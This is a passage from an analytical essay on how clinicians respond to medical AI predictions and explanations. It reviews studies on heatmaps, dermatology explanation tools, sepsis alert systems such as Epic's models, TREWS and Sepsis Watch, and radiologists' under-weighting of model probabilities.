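| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
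| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost because of the biased models, or about a fifth. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have made things slightly worse or may have recovered more than half of the loss, but they very probably didn't recover all of it.

The heatmaps also added 1.5 points with the standard model, not much less than the 2.3 they added with the biased models. If clinicians had used the maps to catch faulty reasoning, the benefit should have been far larger with the biased models. The two figures look more like a small general benefit, or chance.

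It's worrying that the clinicians lost so much accuracy even though they had the history, the examination and the laboratory results, information that is supposed to let them overrule a bad prediction. If the estimates are right, a model without heatmaps would do more harm than good once about a fifth of its predictions were biased like this, because each biased prediction lowers accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raises it. With heatmaps, that share would be about a third. No hospital would knowingly use a model that bad, but a model could reach such a share within one group of patients, such as the very old, while appearing accurate overall.

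### Why the heatmaps recovered so little

The heatmaps may have been poor explanations because they left clinicians with a lot to work out. The map in the published example was not wrong about the model, since a network that estimates age from bones should produce a map that highlights bones. But a clinician had to notice that the colour lay outside the lungs, work out that bones reveal age, and conclude that the "pneumonia" figure was really a figure for age. Even then, the clinician would know only that the prediction was worthless, not whether the patient had pneumonia, which an 85-year-old with respiratory failure may well have. The sensible response would be to ignore the number and rely on one's own judgement, which is hard to do after seeing it. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians must understand both the explanation and the message it is meant to convey.

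The limited evidence on whether more training would help clinicians is discouraging. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments on clinicians who use AI advice in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. In the few that looked at clinicians' knowledge of AI, greater knowledge either made no difference to their performance or made it worse, and teaching them about AI did not change how much they trusted it. Practice at spotting shortcuts on heatmaps might work better than general knowledge of AI.

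Heatmaps may also have reassured clinicians, because a coloured map makes a prediction look as if someone has checked it, whatever the colours show. This was probably not the main effect, since clinicians with heatmaps lost slightly less accuracy to the biased models than clinicians without them. But reassurance may still have offset some of the benefit from other clinicians catching errors.

Heatmaps also add little when the model is good. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The additional gain with the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated this study as having a low risk of bias, a rating it gave to 8 studies, or about 16%.

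### Explanations that use dermatologists' own criteria

A supporter of explanations can accept all this and blame the heatmap, which shows where a model found something but not what it found. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* and built an alternative. Their program distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles in magnified photographs.

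Dermatologists look for certain signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. Fourteen dermatologists chose such signs from an agreed list and outlined where each one appeared on 3,611 images. A program uses a neural network trained on these images to predict the signs, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then names the signs in a sentence and outlines them on the photograph. As in Mittmann's Gleason model, the program uses the named signs to reach its answer. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

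The team tested the program with 116 clinicians in three phases. The clinicians first diagnosed images without help, then with the program's diagnoses, and finally with both the diagnoses and explanations in the doctors' own language. The program's diagnoses clearly improved their balanced accuracy, from 66.2% to 72.3%. With explanations it was 73.2%, but the extra 0.9 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

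Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the program by 18%, both statistically significant. But the average scores rose by only 3 to 4%, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0, on a scale from 1 to 10, for trust. The published figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which tend to run high. For example, if one score goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the mean score is unchanged.

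Clinicians did not reserve the extra trust for correct predictions. When the program was wrong, they agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. The increase of 4.8 points was not significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), but the interval suggests that any benefit of explanations in helping clinicians reject wrong advice was small. Trust was also almost the same whether the program's stated certainty was high or low (6.95 and 6.96).

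Clinicians trusted a melanoma diagnosis somewhat more when the program named the same signs they had picked themselves in the first phase. This is partly reasonable, because agreement on the reasons is some evidence that the diagnosis is right, but it also means that explanations most persuade doctors who already agree with them. The pattern didn't hold for nevi, probably because the program's usual explanation for them was "melanoma simulator", a harmless mole that looks like melanoma. Many participants disagreed with that description, and it gives a doctor little to check.

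### The eye-tracking study

Explanations from a later version of the program did improve dermatologists' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, first with the program's diagnoses and then with its explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The improvement was statistically significant among the 51 dermatologists whose eyes were tracked by webcam, but not among the 25 tracked with a dedicated device, whose accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%.

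Several changes might account for the better result. The new program was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on test images from the same sources as its training images and 76.9% on images from a clinic that had supplied none of them. It showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier program showed every sign it predicted, including doubtful ones. Participants also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. If the shorter explanation made the difference, developers could easily copy it.

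The gain of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, but one image counts for more than 6 points, so many of these individual changes are probably due to chance. In both melanoma experiments, the explanations also came last, and nobody reviewed the images again without them. Some of the gain could therefore come from seeing the images again, as with Paige Prostate. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before. That makes memory an unlikely cause, but dermatologists could still look more carefully the second time or get used to the task.

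The improvement also doesn't show that dermatologists noticed more errors. Among 753 diagnoses with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the program 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. A dermatologist who follows a mostly accurate program more often will usually become more accurate, even without getting better at noticing its errors.

The eye movements support this reading. Dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the program, whether or not they saw an explanation. Without explanations, they made an average of 14.2 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Explanations gave them more to look at in both situations, but the gap hardly changed. In cases where the program was wrong, the team found no significant difference between the phases with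 and without explanations.

### How average accuracy can hide missed errors

A little arithmetic shows why a rise in average accuracy can't answer the question about errors. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the model is right. Suppose that explanations change clinicians' accuracy by $\Delta_R$ in those cases and by $\Delta_W$ in the cases where it is wrong. The overall change is

$$\Delta = q\,\Delta_R + (1-q)\,\Delta_W$$

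If the model is right 80% of the time, and explanations add 5 percentage points to clinicians' accuracy when it is right but subtract 10 when it is wrong, overall accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. A study that reported only the overall figure would make the explanations look helpful, although they had made clinicians worse at noticing errors. A study that includes only correct advice ($q = 1$) can't detect this problem, because any explanation that makes people more likely to follow the advice will raise accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* had this design, as it acknowledges.

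Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did separate right from wrong advice, and compared four ways of presenting it. Their work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether a photograph showed melanoma or a mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the model was right about 10 of them. These were the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no AI:

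| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its certainty only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images that have the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the model was right, the more it hurt when the model was wrong. In every row, the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. On these figures, the explanations changed how strongly people followed the model but not how well they could tell its good advice from its bad. The overall gains depend on the model being right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same and the model were right only half the time, every row would show a net loss, and the most persuasive explanation would show the largest. (The differences between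 the four overall figures were not statistically significant.)

These people had no medical training. Xu and colleagues found a different pattern in 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases from a photograph. Without the model, they put the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases. The model raised this by about 21 points on average. When the model was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

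That is probably too generous. A wrong suggestion can't lower the accuracy of physicians who would have been wrong anyway, and on this task they usually would have been. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73% accuracy, so theirs could drop much further. Xu and colleagues have one better piece of evidence that expertise protects people. They gave the same task to 320 medical students, who were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", meaning that all their correct answers came on images where the model was right. But this measure has the same flaw, because someone who can't diagnose the difficult images alone will count as deferential even if they never deferred to the model.

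Zewe also reports that physicians did best when they saw a prediction without an explanation. Their gain was 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 when the prediction came with a language model's explanation. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with the explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations did harm, but it suggests they are unlikely to have helped much.

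Physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with the written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This could be useful even if it corrects no diagnosis directly, because physicians who know which of their diagnoses are uncertain can refer those patients to a dermatologist. In the first melanoma experiment, by contrast, confidence rose but accuracy did not.

### Correct advice that clinicians reject

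Explanations are also supposed to help with under-reliance. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* describes a 2023 experiment in which 50 radiologists and 75 less specialized doctors and trainees, from 10 countries, each looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus markings on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarizes the results published in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

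Clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice, partly because the advice was right for 40 of the 50 scans. A reader who rejects 15% of the right advice makes 6 errors, while one who follows half of the wrong advice makes 5, although the second reader is far worse at judging advice. With a less accurate model, over-reliance could easily become the larger problem, as it clearly was with Jabbour's biased models.

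Correct advice with markings raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time. Reading time didn't change significantly. This comparison combines the effect of the markings with the effect of being given the right answer, so it can't show what the markings add or whether they help a reader reject wrong advice. Readers, especially the less specialized ones, rated the marked predictions as more useful than the plain ones.

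A marking on a CT scan is probably a better explanation than a heatmap on an X-ray because the reader can look at the marked spot and see whether there is blood. Paige Prostate's mark on a slide works well because the reader can check it in the same way. The reader can quickly dismiss a false mark. But if the program misses a bleed, it makes no mark, so the explanation can't draw the reader's attention to the bleed.

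### Why the results vary

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nineteen of the studies tested explanations, and 13 of those measured performance. Explanations improved performance in 5, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2. Trust and similar attitudes rose in 4 studies, fell in 3 and did not change in 3.

The reviewers attribute this to explanations often increasing trust without making it more appropriate. Trust is appropriate when clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice. An explanation that only makes people follow the model more will help when the model is better than the clinician and do harm when it is worse. Studies with different models, clinicians and proportions of wrong advice will then get different results even if the explanations affect people in the same way. The table from Xu's experiment with the public fits this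 account very well.

Findings on expertise are mixed. The review found that experienced clinicians generally trust AI less and follow wrong advice less often. They also have less to gain from correct advice, so a study of experts may find no improvement where a study of beginners finds a large one. In the first melanoma experiment, the clinicians who knew the imaging method best gained most from explanations, but the eye-tracking experiment found no link with years of experience.

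Some explanations may do more than increase trust. In two of the reviewed studies, clinicians trusted the system less after seeing an explanation of wrong advice, which is what supporters hope for. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In one of those three, clinicians also performed better with explanations of the individual case than with explanations of the model as a whole.

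The format of an explanation can also matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists relied on a language model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step than when it listed possible diagnoses. Clinicians can also respond differently to the same kind of explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images using explanations based on prototypes, which are typical examples to compare with a new image. The sonographers varied in how much they trusted the model and relied on it, and in how well they performed with it.

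"Appropriate trust" describes the goal well, but a developer can't tell from it which explanation will produce that trust. The existing experiments are also a weak guide to what happens after months of use. Only 2 of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, 12 used simulated AI, and only one followed clinicians over time. None gave clinicians feedback on how well they had done with the AI's advice. The omission is strange, because the clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed in Toronto had described learning to trust a tool in much this way, by seeing whether it was right about their own patients.

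## Sepsis alerts and whether hospital staff used them

Hundreds of American hospitals have run sepsis alerts for years, so the alerts provide some evidence of how clinicians respond to a model after seeing it succeed and fail on their own patients.

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many patients who don't have sepsis.

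A sepsis model calculates risk in much the same way as the pneumonia models did, but it repeats the calculation throughout a patient's stay. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that updates each patient's score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. At the University of Michigan, the median patient gets 93 scores, any of which could set off a false alarm. If each score had an independent 0.2% chance of wrongly passing the threshold, 17% of patients without sepsis would set off at least one alarm. Successive scores are closely related in practice, but the risk of a false alarm still builds up over a long stay.

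### Epic's first model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a form of logistic regression, and Epic told hospitals that its AUC was at least 0.76. In 2021, a University of Michigan team published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
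| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 843 of 2,552, or 33%, and specificity was 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. About 6.6% of the patients had sepsis. The positive predictive value follows from these three figures:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.33 \times 0.066}{0.33 \times 0.066 + 0.17 \times 0.934} \approx 0.12$$

So there were about seven false alarms for every true case. But if staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

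Even a correct alert is useful only if staff don't already know the patient has sepsis. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 660 received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis set in or within three hours afterwards. An alert might have sped up treatment for the other 183, about 1 in 38 of all the patients flagged, with or without sepsis.

Healthcare Innovation also reports that 60% of the 1,709 missed patients received timely antibiotics. On these figures, the model flagged about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated promptly, but only 21% of those whom they treated late. It was worst at finding the patients who most needed an alert. (If staff were already acting on the alerts, some of this difference could be because the alerts led to prompt treatment.)

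The model's training probably explains much of this. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, and it also used antibiotics as an input. This is the chest drain problem again, because an antibiotic order is a good sign of sepsis that somebody has already noticed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a later study in which the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a blood culture was ordered. These figures are best read as AUCs, which would make 53% barely better than chance, although Mirugwe presents them as shares of cases identified.

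The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the disagreement with Epic to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, not to a mistake in Epic's calculations. Epic replied that the Michigan team had set the threshold too low, which would produce more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have found even fewer cases than the 33% found in the study. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

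Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that validations of the first model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two county emergency departments, where the model had a positive predictive value of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms per true case, and a median warning time of 0 minutes.

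Staff who get many false alarms may start to ignore all alerts, including the correct ones. This is alert fatigue, a kind of under-reliance learned from experience. At Michigan's rate, a nurse who assumed that every alert was false would be right 88% of the time. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the new mix of patients may have made the model worse, but that accurate alerts can also be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

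### Epic's second model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it more opaque than the first, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases:

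| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold | AUC | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new model did better than the old one at every site and on every measure. Its alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. But the sites differ so much that a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, yet sepsis is much rarer there than in Oregon, so a larger share of its alerts are false.

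The 60% figure also makes the alert look somewhat better than it was. Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alert would have given warning in only about 42% of the total. The definition of sepsis still depends on clinicians, since it requires that they ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated for sepsis doesn't count as a missed case. Because the alerts were live, an alert could also have prompted the orders that made it count as correct, although Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch.

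By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second model, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the second model saves lives.

### TREWS and prompt responses to alerts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals during a study published in 2022. When an alert appears, a doctor or other provider opens a page in the patient's record and confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. The page lists the patient's measurements and stars those that most affected the predicted risk. To choose them, the program replaces each value with the population average and checks how much the prediction changes.

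Reported response rates for most alert systems are only 6 to 45%, according to Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Over two years, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts, and staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. The system's sensitivity was 82%, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This suggests that TREWS users saw far fewer false alarms than Epic users, although the 38% isn't directly comparable with Epic's 12%, which comes from fixed criteria applied to the records.

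The mortality analysis covered only patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, 6,877 in all. After adjustment for symptoms and severity, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when no provider did. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives this as a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies that roughly 14 in 100 patients died with a prompt confirmation and 18 in 100 without one.

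However, the study did not randomize which alerts were confirmed promptly. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the patient has obvious symptoms, or because the ward is quiet and everyone there is getting better care that day. In either case, the patient might have done better than patients whose alerts were confirmed later, even without the alert. Adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. The analysis also compares flagged patients only with other flagged patients, so it can't show how many would have died in a hospital without TREWS. Mirugwe goes too far in writing that the study "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

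A randomized trial of a different machine learning alert, in one emergency department in Thailand, offers firmer evidence for the part of the claim that alerts can speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care.

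### Why clinicians used TREWS

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. None fully understood the model, and some thought it only checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert did. The interviewees didn't think that knowing the system's logic in an individual case would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the starred measurements.

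Clinicians came to trust the system by watching it with different patients, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and seeing studies of its accuracy. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients used to test the model resembled the doctor's own. Clinicians could also ask the developers questions and request changes. After early feedback, the developers delayed the alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This lost some warning time, but a doctor who went to the bedside could usually see something to confirm the alert.

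TREWS also seemed good by comparison with the previous alert. All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS, and one doctor called the previous alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for a blood test even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

The interviews are evidence against the forecast that clinicians won't use a prediction unless they know why a model made it, but they come from one hospital where the system was already popular, and they leave out people who had stopped using it. The clinicians also had the stars on the page, whether or not they thought about them, so nobody knows if they would have accepted TREWS as readily without any explanation. Henry and several colleagues had helped to develop the system, and the paper's affiliations include Bayesian Health, a company founded to commercialize the technology.

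### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. The system uses a deep neural network and doesn't explain individual scores, so it is a better test of whether staff will accept an opaque model. Sendak, Elish and colleagues, who developed and evaluated the system, describe its introduction in *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020).

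The developers trained the model on Duke's own patients and at first ran it without anyone acting on its scores. Clinicians helped define sepsis for the model, an important decision given what went wrong with Epic's billing codes. The hospital then assigned its rapid response nurses, who already dealt with deteriorating patients, to monitor the scores. When a patient's risk is high, a nurse looks at the chart and phones the emergency doctor. The doctor decides whether to treat, and the nurse follows up.

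This arrangement protects the doctor from most false alarms. The doctor also hears about the risk from a colleague who can discuss the patient, although neither can explain how the network arrived at the score. Because a specific person has to respond to each high score, it is clear who should have acted if a patient goes untreated. Sendak and colleagues argue that making a model interpretable is of limited use for accountability, and that developers should put more effort into defining the problem with clinicians, building relationships, respecting professional discretion and acting on feedback.

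They built the system they describe in their case study, which had no comparison group that received explanations. More recent evidence concerns accuracy. Valan and colleagues published a validation at several sites in 2025, and Wong and colleagues list Sepsis Watch and TREWS among the systems whose reported performance is generally better than that of Epic's second model.

### What adoption depended on

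Hospitals decide whether to install a sepsis model, and their nurses and doctors then decide whether to act on its alerts. Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's first model before anyone outside the company had properly tested it, largely because it came with software they already had. Neither accuracy nor explanation can have mattered much in that decision.

Whether staff got explanations doesn't account for the differences in how they responded. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, the most readable type of the three, but Epic disclosed little about it, so doctors couldn't see the formula or benefit from its simplicity. Duke's staff worked with a deep network that gave no reasons for its output.

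Accuracy probably matters a great deal, since people learn to ignore a system that is wrong seven times out of eight. But TREWS and Sepsis Watch also had better workflows and more support from colleagues than a standard pop-up alert, so their success can't be credited to accuracy alone. Mirugwe considers clinicians' involvement in designing TREWS a major reason for its better results, but acknowledges that TREWS also differed from Epic's model in its data, definition of sepsis and institutional support. These factors are hard to separate even in principle, because a trusted colleague's recommendation is more useful when the system is accurate, and clinicians can learn that it is accurate only if somebody records what happened to the patients.

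None of the three systems provides a comparison between staff who saw explanations and staff who didn't, so they can't show what explanation adds.

### When clinicians say they want an explanation

Clinicians often ask for explanations in interviews, as they did in Toronto. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, studied when clinicians want them. In 2024 they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours in advance. They report that senior clinicians want an explanation mainly when the alert differs from their own view or contains new information, and that junior staff want more detail, partly to learn from it.

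This is plausible, but only 2 of the 14 participants said that experience affects the need for explanations. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most at first and less once people know a tool. None of the participants had worked with an AI-driven tool of this kind, so they were largely predicting their own needs. The prediction does fit what the TREWS users said after six months.

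The researchers also showed the clinicians two explanations of the same alert, produced by different methods, which disagreed about the most important factors. In one case, only one method named the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's existing alarm. The disagreement didn't trouble the clinicians much, as long as the alert was right. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would examine the patient anyway.

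That attitude makes sense for an alert meant only to send someone to the bedside. However, every alert in the exercise was correct, so we can learn little from the interviews about the situation in which the senior clinicians said they wanted an explanation. Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when its output matched their own thinking, much like the clinicians in the first melanoma experiment.

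Other interviews show more enthusiasm for explanations. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, had psychologists at a Danish online clinic try a program that suggests which treatment a patient needs. Explanations helped build their trust, especially charts of the model's uncertainty and lists of the answers for and against each suggestion. But they would rely on the program only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, found that 16 HIV clinicians and support staff wanted predictions they could understand and act on. The psychologists used invented patient records and the HIV staff used a mock-up with fixed risk levels, so neither group could learn whether the program was right about real patients.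 People may judge a program by the reasons it gives when they have no track record to go by.

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, showed 11 Dutch clinicians several kinds of explanation and concluded that scores for each feature may seem unbelievable because they are so simple. Some of the clinicians were also uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision even if they trusted the AI enough. If that unease comes from the question of who is to blame, an explanation won't remove it.

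### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Clinicians' use of a good system can also fall within weeks. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a decision support program built on several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one of which had the program. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but clinicians' use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

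The odds that a doctor would open the program fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 17% chance six hours later. Yesil attributes this to exhaustion, but having fewer new decisions to make late in a shift could produce a similar pattern, and the decline over four weeks could be due to fading novelty. Doctors were much more likely to use the program for radiology consultations, so they seem to have opened it when they expected it to be worth the time.

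Doctors had to choose to consult SHAKED each time, whereas a sepsis alert appears automatically. This helps only if staff still read the alerts. Duke dealt with both problems by paying nurses to watch the scores, which a hospital without a rapid response team may find hard to afford.

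## Radiologists given a model's probabilities

A radiologist who gets a model's estimate for a chest X-ray has to combine it with a judgement based largely on the same image, whereas a nurse who gets a sepsis alert can go and examine the patient. The radiologist's task is increasingly common. According to Knowable Magazine, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology.

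Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists use a model's probabilities. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. About 60% had worked with AI tools before. The figures below come from the paper's August 2026 revision.

### X-rays with and without a model's help

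The radiologists read X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with a model's probabilities, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and its surroundings.

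Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33, who worked for a Vietnamese hospital group, assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the model and then with it. These repeated assessments show how each radiologist's estimates for the same patient changed.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the team asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read every case with its history, and counted a finding as present if the average probability they gave was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those specialists, who could all make the same mistake.

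The model had an AUC of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the radiologists' unaided estimates with the model's reached 0.88. The radiologists did not achieve this improvement when they were shown the model's predictions. The gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18%, but their average error did not fall significantly, and they took about 4% longer.

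The patient's history did help, but only slightly. It reduced the average error by 4%, or about 0.01 from an average of 0.22 (the error of somebody who gives a healthy patient a 22% chance of disease). The gain still supports the premise that clinicians know things missing from the model's data, at least until developers give the model the history too.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Predictions helped when the model was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the model was unsure, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. Open distrust of the model doesn't explain this. The team had told participants about the model's record and shown them 50 example cases, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

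### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with somebody who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is in people with the disease than in people without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the team described a radiologist's final probability $p$ as

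$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = d\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + b\,\log L$$

Here $p_0$ is the radiologist's own estimate and $L$ is the likelihood ratio of the model's prediction. The radiologist gives weight $d$ to the first and $b$ to the second. A perfect reasoner has $d = b = 1$ and calculates $L$ given what the radiologist already knows, so that evidence that both the radiologist and the model used counts only once.

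The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight (estimated $d = 0.88$) and the model's about a quarter of the weight it should have had (estimated $b = 0.26$). The team calls this form of under-reliance automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the same data and also found automation neglect.

The second error concerns $L$. The radiologists' answers fitted the formula best when $L$ treated the model's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This error matters more than the first because counting shared evidence twice can move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Giving the model too little weight, by itself, moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough, which is still at least as good as having no model.

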